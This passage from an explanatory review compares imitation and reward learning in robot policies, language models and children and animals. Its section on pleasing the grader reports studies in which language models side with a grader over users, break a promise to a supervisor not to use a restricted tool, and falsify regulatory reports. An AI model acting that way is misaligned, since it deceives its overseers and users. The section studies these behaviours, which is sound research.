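For these learners, the expectations come from the training tasks. Suppose that 1,000 training tasks could have begun in the red cup's scene: 600 about a kind of object, 300 about a color and 100 about a location. Someone who only wanted to clear the spot could have moved the cup in any of four directions, so a quarter of the 100 location tasks would have produced this demonstration. Bayes' rule then gives the three kinds of task weights of 600, 300 and 25, or probabilities of about 65%, 32% and 3%.

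A copying network that fits its training data well will therefore move the blue cup in about 65% of runs and the red plate in 32%. A reward learner with the same training can average the three possible rewards. If it is allowed to move only one object, it will choose the blue cup every time. If the person meant "red things", the copier would be right in about a third of runs and the reward learner in none. Inferring a reward does not remove the ambiguity, because both learners rely on the same 1,000 tasks to guess what the person meant.

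A second demonstration can clarify the task much more than a better algorithm can. If the person also moves a blue cup from a different spot, "move the cup" is the only interpretation that fits both demonstrations. Instant Policy's results with new shapes follow this pattern, rising from 40% to 90% as the demonstrations covered more objects. A written description can also help, as in MT3, which largely avoids the ambiguity because its description names the skill and the object.

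More demonstrations may not help if the new task lies outside the prior. If no training task depended on color, "move red things" starts with a probability of zero, and Bayes' rule keeps it there however many red objects the person moves. What a robot can perceive can impose the same limit. Instant Policy represents objects only by shape and position, so it cannot detect that the cup is red. Real networks follow Bayes' rule only loosely, and updating their weights on enough demonstrations can overcome a poor starting point, though this gives up the benefit of needing only one. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, a reward learned from scratch caught up with the meta-trained one at about 20 demonstrations.

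Patel and colleagues saw what a narrow prior does on a real robot that had trained on only three ways of folding laundry. When the demonstration showed a fold from the bottom up, the robot folded the right sleeve instead in 6 of 25 attempts. In four others, one arm started the correct fold while the other folded the left sleeve. A policy that received the instruction in words succeeded all 25 times. (People can also coach some generalist policies in words while they work.)

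A reward learner could make the same mistake. If someone showed PEMIRL an ant running sideways, it would probably infer a reward for running forward or backward, because it had trained only on those directions. Training the ant on that reward for another 18 million steps would make it run faster in the wrong direction.

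## Robot policies that carry copied behavior to new bodies

The laundry robot that confused its folds had trained on only three folds. A *generalist robot policy* is a single large network that imitates demonstrations of many tasks, often by many kinds of robot, so it has far more examples to use in new situations. These policies are the strongest evidence that copied behavior can carry over to new tasks and bodies.

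### One network, many robots

Most generalist policies are *vision-language-action models*. Developers start with a vision-language model and train it to output robot commands. Most of the training data comes from people steering robots through tasks. The network receives recent camera images and joint positions ($o$) and a prompt ($C$) such as "put the cup in the sink". It learns to predict the demonstrator's next commands, which is behavioral cloning with more inputs.

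Many of these models generate commands by starting with random numbers and refining them over a few steps, which lets the policy produce one of several demonstrated movements instead of averaging them. If half the demonstrators went around a cup on the left and half on the right, the average movement would knock the cup over.

Robots differ in their number of joints, so a shared network needs a common format for commands. Developers can give every robot the same long list of command slots and leave some empty. They can also use commands that describe how the hand should move, such as 5 centimeters to the left, which each robot's software converts to joint angles. In both cases, the policy usually commands positions instead of forces. The heavy cart hit the wall because its policy copied a force, but a robot arm has a conventional controller that supplies the force needed to reach a position.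 Copying can therefore work better with a heavier arm than with a heavier cart.

Open X-Embodiment (2023), the public collection that ReWiND also used, was an early attempt to pool data on a large scale. Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026), in *LAP*, point out that it covers only a few dozen types of robot, because adding new hardware is much harder than adding new scenes or tasks. According to Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations*, policies trained on many robots have often done little better than policies trained only on data from the test robot.

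### Folding shirts on an unfamiliar pair of arms

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, report much stronger transfer in *π0.7*. Their policy, also called π0.7, has about five billion parameters. The folding demonstrations came mostly from small, light two-armed robots, but the researchers had π0.7 fold T-shirts with two UR5e industrial arms, which are much longer and heavier and stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge. The training data included other tasks on the UR5e but no laundry folding, so only the combination of robot and task was new.

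π0.7 succeeded in 80% of attempts. For comparison, ten expert operators steered the same arms by remote control. They averaged about 375 hours of experience but had never folded a shirt with a UR5e, and each made three attempts without practicing first. They succeeded in 80.6% of attempts. With only 30 human attempts, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the near-tie is partly luck. The operators also completed slightly more of the task on average (90.9% to 85.6%) and would probably have improved with practice.

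The policy also moved differently from its demonstrators. Operators of the small robots often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the UR5e, π0.7 grasped the cloth from straight above, which suits that arm better. In another test, the demonstrators had used one arm to hold a bag open and the other to put a shirt inside, but a single UR5e, which can reach higher, lowered the shirt into the bag.

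A clone that could only replay old movements would not do this. But π0.7 had trained on other tasks with the UR5e, so it may have combined that arm's usual way of grasping with folding steps from the smaller robots, rather than inventing new movements.

### Instructions, labels and pictures of the goal

The training data for π0.7 includes clumsy and failed attempts, which a plain clone would also copy. Ai and colleagues therefore add information to the prompt:

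- instructions for the whole task and the current step, such as "peel vegetables" and "pick up the peeler"
- labels for the length of the attempt, its quality from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake
- *subgoal images*, which show how the scene should look a few seconds later

The labels describe what happened during training, but in use the prompt always specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a run faster than about 85% of the examples.

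Suppose half the demonstrators grasp a shirt by the corner and half by the middle, and the top label goes to 80% of the corner attempts but only 20% of the others. A plain clone chooses the corner half the time. By Bayes' rule, a clone that asks for the top label chooses it 80% of the time. A technique called *guidance* strengthens this preference, roughly as follows:

$$\pi_{\text{guided}}(a) \;\propto\; \pi(a \mid C)\left[\frac{\pi(a \mid C)}{\pi(a \mid C_{\text{without labels}})}\right]^{\beta}$$

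With $\beta = 1.7$, one of the values Ai and colleagues use, the odds in favor of the corner rise from 4:1 to about 42:1. The term in brackets is proportional to the chance that an attempt with this action gets the requested label. Guidance therefore works somewhat like a reward for highly rated actions, but it can only reweight actions that the policy already produces.

To test the labels, Ai and colleagues trained models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% and 100% of their laundry demonstrations. Performance kept improving as they added worse data with labels, but adding the same data without labels could make it worse.

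A separate model generates the subgoal images. It learned from robot demonstrations and human video to predict the scene at the end of each step, and it was also trained on many web images. While the robot works, the model generates new subgoals at least every four seconds. π0.7 achieved its 80% success rate on shirts with these images, which significantly improved its folding on the UR5e. The images were also critical in a test where the robot had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the researchers had collected data only for the opposite direction.

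Task diversity also mattered. Ai and colleagues trained one model without the 20% of the data that had the greatest task diversity, and another without a random 20%. The first model did much worse on short new tasks. This matches what Patel and colleagues found for one-shot imitation.

π0.7 performed some short new tasks immediately, such as pressing the plunger of a French press. For longer ones, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a person coached it through each step in words. The researchers then trained a second model on those instructions to take over from the coach, and the robot did about as well as with live coaching. Nobody had to steer the robot through the new task.

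Success rates were generally 60 to 80% on new tasks, or on familiar tasks with a new robot, and often exceeded 90% on familiar combinations of task and robot. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that with so much data it is hard to be sure anything is new, because similar movements may appear under other labels.

### Copying human hands

People can record themselves doing housework much more easily than they can steer a robot through it. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) treated the human body as one more kind of robot. People wore cameras on their heads and wrists, and software tracked 17 points on each hand. The researchers used the positions of the palm and two fingers in place of a gripper's position. The software could not reliably tell how far a hand was open, so the policy learned when to open and close the gripper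 from robot data alone.

The researchers collected three to five hours of human video for each of four tests and mixed it equally with robot data from the most similar task. In each test, something important appeared only in the human video.

| Test | Shown only in human video | Score with robot data alone | Score with human video added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The kitchen | 32% | 71% |
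| Tidying a dresser | The bedroom | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | Some of the objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by color | 57% | 78% |

Each experiment had only 20 to 40 trials, so the smaller gains are uncertain. The egg result is especially informative because the robot data included examples of putting eggs in cartons but not of sorting them. Without the human video, the robot placed the eggs more or less at random. The published version of Kareer and colleagues' paper adds a harder task, sorting tools into a box and latching the lid. Human video raised the task progress score on that task by 59 points.

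Human video helped only when the base model had already trained on varied robot data. The researchers repeated the tests with base models trained on none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the available variety of scenes and tasks. Human video did not help the models trained on none or a quarter. The gains became clear at three quarters and grew further when the training included other kinds of robot. More robot training alone did not teach the robot to sort eggs, so that information must have come from the video.

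One possible explanation is that varied training leads the network to represent a human hand and a gripper in similar ways. The network's internal representations of human and robot data overlapped more as variety increased, though this is only a correlation.

The robots learned both what to do next and how to do it from the human video. Kareer and colleagues tested this on the spice rack by using human video to train only the part that chooses the next step or only the part that controls movement. In the first case, the robot sometimes picked up bottles that were already on the tray. In the second, the system kept selecting the pick-up step long after the robot had picked up the bottle.

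### Robots that were not in the training data

π0.7 had already trained on the UR5e, while LAP tackles robots that are entirely absent from the training data. Zha and colleagues convert recorded movements into phrases such as "move forward 5 cm" and train the vision-language part of the network to predict them. A smaller network produces the actual commands, so the robot doesn't have to wait for the text. The idea is that ordinary words preserve more of what the network learned from images and text than arbitrary codes for motor commands do.

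Zha and colleagues tested LAP on three new single-arm setups, with two tasks on each and 20 trials per task. It succeeded in more than half of the trials on average, about twice the rate of the best model trained on the same data with a different way of representing actions. Every publicly released model they tested scored zero.

Piseno, Tevet and Liu (2026) object in *Cloak* that LAP's tests of new bodies were limited. The grippers all had two parallel jaws and the same color, so the view from the wrist camera hardly changed. RDT2, another project, used the same gripper throughout. A gripper fills much of the wrist camera's view, and a policy can come to depend on the gripper's appearance, as the driving network came to depend on the brake light.

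Cloak uses the robot's known shape to hide the gripper from the vision network. During training, it randomly alters the outline of the hidden area so that the policy doesn't come to depend on one gripper's shape. It also translates commands between bodies by matching two fingertips and calculating the joint angles that put them in the right places. The researchers trained Cloak on data from one arm and gripper, then ran 48 trials per method on each body. The table gives average task progress.

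| Body | LAP | Same base policy without the mask | Cloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper from the training data | 87.9% | 89.3% | 88.0% |
| New gripper | 60.9% | 69.0% | 85.1% |
| New arm and gripper | 68.5% | 69.5% | 86.3% |
| Five-fingered hand | 60.2% | 54.4% | 81.8% |

The middle column shows results for the same kind of policy that scored zero on new robots in Zha and colleagues' tests. It did better here partly because Piseno and colleagues gave partial credit and translated its commands. Some of the earlier failure may therefore have come from incompatible joint commands, even though the policy could identify the right movement.

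Hiding the gripper clearly helped, but switching to the five-fingered hand was a smaller change than it sounds. The robot used only the thumb and middle finger to position its grip, like two jaws, which was enough for the tasks. Someone also had to specify which fingertips corresponded. Cloak shows that a copied skill can still work after a large change in appearance if the movement can be translated geometrically, but it does not cover skills that need all five fingers.

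In simulation, Sridhar and colleagues trained policies on several robots and then on 50 demonstrations per task from a new one. Training the policies to predict the path of the robot's hand across the camera image helped more than training them to predict object locations or descriptions of movement. But on an arm with a gripper that was missing from the earlier data, transfer still worked much less well than training on the same amount of data from that robot.

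### Predicting the video first

LAP and Cloak both need recordings that include robot commands. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, describe a way to learn from video without them. Their model, DreamZero, starts from a large video generator and learns to predict the coming images along with the commands that would produce them:

$$\pi(o_{\text{next}}, a \mid o, C) = \underbrace{p(o_{\text{next}} \mid o, C)}_{\text{what should happen}} \;\times\; \underbrace{p(a \mid o, o_{\text{next}})}_{\text{how this body makes it happen}}$$

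SAIL divided the problem similarly. Video from any body can improve the first factor, while the second has to come from the robot's own data.

Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of demonstrations by a two-armed robot. On ten tasks missing from this data, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, it made 39.5% progress on average, compared with 16.3% for the best ordinary vision-language-action model. They then added video of nine of these tasks, without any commands. Twelve minutes of human video raised progress on the nine tasks from 38.3% to 54.3%, and 20 minutes of video from another robot raised it to 55.4%. The standard errors are 8 to 10 points, so these gains are promising but not firmly established. The tasks were also no longer entirely new to the model, since it had seen them in the video.

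To control a different robot, DreamZero needed about 30 minutes of recordings from that robot. Most of its failures came from bad video predictions, which the robot then carried out faithfully.

### Whether a stated goal is still copying

All of these policies are direct imitation, since none retains a reward. But π0.7 also receives a subgoal image, which shows the result to aim for. The same image can work for two robots that need different movements to reach that result. Ai and colleagues note that predicting actions from such images is essentially an inverse dynamics problem. The 80% result is therefore stronger evidence that copying transfers when the policy is given a goal than that copied movements transfer on their own.

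The goals also come from imitation, because the image model learned from examples what the end of a step looks like. It doesn't search for a better result. If a new drawer were too small for shirts folded the usual way, π0.7 would probably keep making the usual fold until somebody changed the instruction. A robot rewarded for getting shirts into the drawer could practice until it found a smaller fold, as long as crumpled shirts didn't also earn the reward.

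π0.7 gets a picture of the next result but no reward, so it can try again after a failure without learning from it. XIRL turned a similar idea into a reward, so that new bodies could find their own movements through practice. But π0.7 could attempt the shirt task on the UR5e immediately, without the dozens of failed attempts that practice might have required.

No experiment has yet compared the two approaches directly on these tasks. Such a comparison would need to give a learner with an inferred reward the same robot, the same demonstrations and time to practice. Each system's developers also ran most of its tests. Piseno and colleagues' test of LAP is an exception, but they were promoting a competing method.

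Some of the behavior that π0.7 copied came from practice with a reward. An earlier Physical Intelligence system, π\*0.6 (2025), used reinforcement learning to improve copied policies on tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry. Ai and colleagues included recordings from that training in π0.7's data. π0.7 was competitive with the specialists on every task, and faster at building boxes and folding difficult laundry. When the researchers left out all recordings of robots acting on their own during evaluations, π0.7 did worse on all of these tasks. Its ability to fold laundry on the UR5e may therefore come partly from reward-based practice on other robots.

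## Language models trained on demonstrations and on rewards

π0.7 copied recordings of robots that had practiced for a reward, and developers of language models mix the two methods as well. A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Its developers then usually have it imitate written answers and practice for a score.

In the terms used for the maze, the state is the text so far, an action is the next *token* (a word or part of a word), and the dynamics add that token to the text. These dynamics never change, but the task can change after training, for example when the prompt contains a new rule.

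*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) makes the tokens of written answers as probable as possible, so it is behavioral cloning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from three sources:

- a program that checks the answer
- a *reward model* fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers
- IRL, which infers the score from the same written answers that SFT would copy

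Reward models usually assume that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}}$$

An answer that scores two points higher therefore wins 88 times in 100, like the short corridor in the maze. Most comparisons with SFT take their rewards from a checker or human choices, so they are only indirect evidence about IRL. They also freeze the model after training, whichever method they used, and don't re-optimize for the reward under the new rules. They therefore test only whether practicing for a score produces a more adaptable *policy*.

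### New rules for old games

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning on a reward learned from human choices. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better on unfamiliar inputs, especially very unfamiliar ones, but gave less varied answers.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used a checker and two tasks, each with a text version and a version with images. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the values. In the other task, the model followed written directions through city streets, giving its moves as compass directions during training and as turns such as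 "slightly left" in the test.

The table gives success under the changed rules. For navigation, it is the share of individual steps that were correct.

| Task | Starting model | After more SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

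Reinforcement learning outperformed SFT every time, but its gains were modest, and on the card task the model still failed about 85% of the time. Most of the gap came from SFT making the model worse. In text navigation, SFT lowered performance by 79.5 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 11. Reinforcement learning also depended on copying, because Chu and colleagues first had to fine-tune the model on demonstrations to stabilize the format of its answers.

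### Why fine-tuned models ignored the new rules

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced this collapse and looked for its cause. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their fine-tuned models learned Sokoban with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". When the test prompt replaced these commands with the numbers 1 to 4, success fell to nearly zero.

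Lin and colleagues tested what the models had learned in a fake environment where the prompt asked for numbers but the scoring accepted only the old words. The models did almost as well as on the original task, so they could still solve the puzzle but were ignoring the instructions. Early in training, most of their answers had followed the new instructions, but they lost this ability because the instructions in the demonstrations never varied.

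Lin and colleagues then replaced the four commands with random words in every training example and stated the words' meanings in the prompt. Success rose markedly with unseen commands but collapsed in the fake environment. Training with varied card values produced the same pattern in the card game. Likewise, a cloned policy in the maze needed both the slip rate as an input and demonstrations with varied slip rates.

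Reinforcement learning may avoid some of this damage because it strengthens answers the model already gives. Lin and colleagues cite earlier findings that reinforcement learning leaves a model closer to its starting point than supervised fine-tuning does. When they kept their fine-tuned models close to the starting point, the models handled new instructions better, but varied prompts helped more.

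Harder puzzles, such as larger grids with two boxes, required demonstrations that included written reasoning. With both reasoning and varied prompts, SFT matched or beat the reinforcement learning baselines. However, Lin and colleagues took the reasoning from a model they had first trained by reinforcement learning on each task, keeping only its correct answers, so the SFT model's ability came partly from reinforcement learning. Chu and colleagues' reinforcement learning model, by contrast, was trained under only one set of rules, so training on rewards can reduce the need for varied demonstrations.

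Other replies point to the training conditions. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the training data to narrow the gap in vision-language models. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) finds that a model fine-tuned on long reasoning first gets worse outside its training tasks, then recovers and overtakes the starting model, so stopping early would make SFT look worse than it is. Longer training had the opposite effect in Lin and colleagues' experiments with fixed prompts, so results from a single checkpoint can make SFT look either worse or better than it is.

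### Rewards inferred from written answers

Two studies from 2024 applied IRL to language models. In *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, Li, Zeng and colleagues learned a reward and a policy together from demonstrations, and their models outperformed ordinary SFT on standard benchmarks. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier and colleagues adapted IQ-Learn, the method whose reward failed on the disabled ant. Their version performed well and kept the model's answers more varied. Neither study changed a task's rules after training, so both are better evidence about imitation than about transfer.

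It is odd that learning a reward first helps at all, because neither the inferred reward nor the answers the model writes itself can contain any information about people's wishes that was missing from the data. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) examine why this extra step should be useful. They mostly use rewards learned from human choices, but note that similar arguments apply to demonstrations.

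They begin by proving that, under ideal conditions, the detour makes no difference. Any policy defines a reward for a whole answer, the logarithm of its probability:

$$r_{\pi}(\text{answer}) = \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Suppose the reward model can express every reward of the form $\log \pi$ and no others, and training always finds the best fit. Then learning a reward and optimizing it with a bonus for randomness gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the human choices. The learned reward is the same $\log \pi$ that reproduced the old policy under any dynamics.

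They prove a similar result for SPIN, which trains a model to prefer the demonstrated answer to one of its own. In the simplest version of SPIN, the average update equals that of SFT. The updates against the model's own answers average to zero, because the model samples each answer in proportion to its probability and the probabilities must add up to 1. Li, Zeng and colleagues found that their IRL method is related to SPIN, so using a reward or the model's own answers doesn't guarantee that a method does more than copy the demonstrations.

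### Judging can be simpler than producing

Swamy and colleagues found that fitting a reward model first did help in practice. They trained models to summarize posts, using people's choices between pairs of summaries. One policy learned directly from the choices through a method called DPO. For the other, they fitted a reward model to the same choices, had a policy write 25 summaries of each post, and ran DPO on the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest.

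With the same starting model and number of training steps, the policy trained through the reward model wrote better summaries, as judged by GPT-4o. Without new human data, the same procedure even improved a policy that had already learned directly from the choices.

Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for why learning a reward model first helps. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference, which is evidence against the idea that the extra summaries simply made training easier. A wide range of comparisons wasn't essential either. When all the comparisons came from one model's summaries, learning a reward model first still improved a policy already trained with DPO, though it only matched direct training when starting from the original fine-tuned model.

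They favor the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A simple reward takes less data to learn, and it limits the policy search to policies that are best for some simple reward. In Abbeel and Ng's grid, too, the reward was much shorter to write down than a policy. For summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several candidates almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

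On this account, the advantage should disappear when judging an answer is no simpler than producing one. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", for instance, a score for each answer already determines the policy, so learning the scores is as hard as learning what to say. The advantage should also disappear if direct training could be limited to policies that are best for simple rewards, but Swamy and colleagues know of no convenient way to do that without learning the reward first.

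The reward models ranked summaries from unfamiliar sources better than rewards derived from a policy did, but they were also better by the same margin on ordinary held-out comparisons. They may therefore have done well on new material because they had learned the original task better, not because rewards are especially robust to change.

### Learning to please the grader

Training a model with rewards can also teach it to work out what the *grader*, the automated process that assigns the score, will reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this *reward-seeking*. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 after stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

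Behavior alone usually can't reveal reward-seeking, because graders normally reward what developers want. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and papers in which the grader rewards a coding style $f$ while another party, such as the users, prefers the opposite. A second copy got documents with these preferences swapped. The difference between the copies measures how far the model sides with the grader:

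$$\text{gap} = \text{rate of } f \text{ when the grader wants } f \;-\; \text{rate of } f \text{ when the other party wants } f$$

The conflict is essential because a model that learned only that graders like a style might otherwise adopt it on the assumption that users like it too.

Højmark and colleagues tested models saved at several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the models sided more with the grader as reinforcement learning went on. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish the task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

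| Model | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late model broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents. Its honesty in the last column therefore seems to depend largely on its belief that the grader wanted honesty. The shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, reports the same pattern in a test about falsifying regulatory reports.

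Højmark and colleagues also checked the method by training models to please one particular party, and the measured gap on short coding tasks correctly favored that party. But the results for o3 come from a single training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with a checker, and did not find it. Reinforcement learning can apparently increase reward-seeking, but it doesn't always do so.

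### Why variety may not help

Varied training is the usual fix for a policy that learns the wrong goal, and it worked for the CoinRun agent. Højmark and colleagues warn that it may fail against reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward scores high on every new task, so training cannot penalize it.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

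A simplified calculation shows how training on more than one task can favor reward-seeking over tricks that each work on only one task. Suppose that each of 200 training updates raises the weight of every strategy that works on the current task by 10%, and that each trick starts with 10,000 times the weight of reward-seeking. If all the updates are on one task, the trick for that task and reward-seeking grow equally, so the trick keeps its lead. If the updates are split evenly between two tasks that need different tricks, each trick gains weight in 100 updates, while reward-seeking gains weight in all 200. Reward-seeking's weight relative to each trick then grows by a factor of $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800, so it overtakes both.

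This assumes that reward-seeking learned on one task carries over fully to the other. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with another toy model, in which enough variety can make up for a very low initial probability of reward-seeking. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows in a small simulation that a trait that doesn't affect the score can still spread if it tends to appear in high-scoring answers. But a trait that no answer displays cannot spread.

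### Whose intent the policy carries

The case for rewards assumed that an agent optimizing the right reward would pursue what the reward stands for. A reward-seeking model violates this assumption even when the grader makes no mistakes. It can earn the same scores as a model that shares its developers' aims, then behave differently when the grader is absent or rewards something else. Chu and colleagues' results suggest that skills learned through training on rewards can transfer to new rules, but they don't show what aims a model will use those skills to pursue.

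Inferring a better reward from demonstrations would not necessarily solve this, because the inferred reward becomes the model's grader once the model trains on it. None of these studies tested whether models trained by IRL become reward-seekers. Copying does not guarantee protection either. Højmark and colleagues used SFT to create their test models, including one that aimed to satisfy the grader, so a clone can pick up the same aim if its demonstrations display it.

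OpenAI, however, reports that reinforcement learning on a set of beneficial traits improved its models' alignment broadly. If the models came to value those traits for their own sake, then training on a reward instilled intended values that carried over well beyond the training tasks. But a model that seeks reward might also do well on alignment tests, since it would try to give the answers that the tests reward. Giving OpenAI's models contrasting beliefs about their grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, would help distinguish these explanations.

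## Copying actions and pursuing goals in children, adults and other animals

Children, apes and birds learn by watching, and psychologists have asked for decades whether they copy a demonstrator's actions or pursue the same result. Psychologists call it *imitation* when the learner copies the form of the action, and *emulation* when the learner reproduces the result by its own means, as when someone sees a friend crack a nut with a stone and then cracks one with a hammer. *Overimitation* means copying steps that visibly contribute nothing to the result.

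*Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) traces the idea of emulation to a 1987 study of chimpanzees by Michael Tomasello and colleagues. Tomasello named it in 1990. Nagell, Olguin and Tomasello ran the best-known early test, reported in *Processes of social learning in the tool use of chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (1993). They gave chimpanzees and two-year-old children a rakelike tool and put something desirable out of reach. Some saw a person use the tool one way, and others saw it used another way. The children copied the method they had seen, but the chimpanzees behaved the same after either demonstration. In both species, those who saw a demonstration did better than those who saw none, so the chimpanzees had learned something about what the tool could achieve.

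*Social transmission of tool use and tool manufacture in Goffin cockatoos* distinguishes two kinds of emulation: *goal emulation*, in which the learner attributes a goal to the demonstrator, and *result emulation*, in which it only reproduces the result. Only goal emulation resembles inferring a reward, and most of the findings on cockatoos fit result emulation.

### Failed acts and a lamp

One way to test for goal inference is to hide the result. In a 1995 experiment by Andrew Meltzoff, 18-month-old children watched an adult try to do something and fail, then completed the act themselves. They had never seen the result, so they could not have been copying it. *The direct perception hypothesis* counts this as evidence of goal emulation, while Horner and Whiten caution that there could be other explanations. For instance, handling the object might suggest the finished act.

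In *Copying results and copying actions in the process of social learning*, Call, Carpenter and Tomasello (2005) used a similar procedure with chimpanzees and children. The chimpanzees mainly copied results, whereas the children often copied actions. According to Horner and Whiten, chimpanzees who saw one of two methods fail tended to try the other.

In 2002, Gergely, Bekkering and Király showed 14-month-old infants an adult switching on a lamp with her forehead. The infants were more likely to use their own heads if her hands had been free than if she had been holding a blanket around herself. The researchers concluded that when her hands were free, the infants inferred that she must have had a reason to use her head.

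*Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* (Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues, 2012) proposes that the scene simply distracted the infants. When the researchers changed how eye-catching the surroundings were in the two conditions, the results were the opposite of what rational imitation predicts.

Posture offers another explanation. Infants may need to lean on their hands to touch the lamp with their heads, so they may copy most readily when the adult's hands are on the table too. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* reports that infants copied most when the adult's hands were free and when she kept each hand on a ball on the table, although the balls kept her hands busy. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, dispute the evidence for a related account based on posture,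 so the question is not settled. Even so, the lamp task is weak evidence that infants infer goals at 14 months, and the tasks with failed acts are better evidence for slightly older children.

### The transparent box

Horner and Whiten tested whether learners switch strategy when they can see how a device works. A person put a tool into a hole in the top of a box, where it only hit a barrier, and then into a hole in the front, where it pulled out a reward. The box was either opaque or clear, and the clear one let observers see that the first step did nothing.

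The learners were 12 chimpanzees aged two to six at a Ugandan sanctuary and 16 children aged three and four in Scotland. Half of each group started with the opaque box and half with the clear one, and both halves then switched. The table gives the median share of tool insertions that went into the useless top hole.

| Learners | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
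| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees largely dropped the useless step once they could see inside the box, but the children kept it. The second row is the most relevant to transfer. Chimpanzees that started with the clear box mostly kept skipping the top hole when they could no longer see inside, so what they had learned about the mechanism seems to have carried over.

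It is less clear that the chimpanzees imitated when the box was opaque. Poking sticks into holes comes naturally to them, so they may have learned only where to poke. They did tend to open the front door as the demonstrator had. Those who saw her lift it lifted it 96% of the time, compared with 33% for those who saw her slide it. But they could have been reproducing the door's movement instead of hers. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* notes that overimitation studies pay little attention to this difference.

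The finding that apes drop visibly useless steps is better supported. The evidence includes Clay and Tennie's 2018 study of bonobos, and *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that bonobos, chimpanzees and orangutans all go straight for the goal.

### Why children copy useless steps

Lyons and colleagues, who introduced the term "overimitation" in 2007, proposed that children automatically treat every deliberate action by a demonstrator as necessary, and so misunderstand how the box works. On rival accounts, children know that the step is useless but copy it because that is how people do it, or to get along with the demonstrator.

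Some of the evidence fits the idea that people copy useless steps because they mistakenly think those steps are necessary. Horner and Whiten's experimenter left the room and told the children she couldn't see them, which should have weakened any wish to please her, but they copied anyway. *Social Learning in the Real-World* found overimitation in children and adults who did not know they were in an experiment and had no social interaction with the demonstrator. *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* studied 131 children aged nine and ten and found that using the same tool for useless and useful steps increased copying, as did an earlier failure. Horner and Whiten used one tool for both holes in their box, which may have encouraged overimitation.

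Other findings are hard to explain as mistakes. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, copying a useless act was associated with rating it as sillier. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* reports that adults copy useless steps more faithfully than preschool children do, though adults presumably understand the devices better. In Horner and Whiten's pilot study, children told the experimenter they thought the game was about copying her.

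Children may have both kinds of motive. The dual-process study found that children copied friendly and unfriendly demonstrators equally at first. Once they knew more than one way to solve the task, they preferred the friendly demonstrator's way. This suggests that children copy by default when a problem is unfamiliar, and that social preferences matter more when they can choose between methods.

A child's behavior in a new situation should depend on why she copied. If she believes that the top hole matters, she should keep using it until she learns from experience that it doesn't. A child who thinks that the game is to copy has also inferred a goal, but one that includes how the task is done. She should stop using the top hole if someone tells her that only getting the sticker counts.

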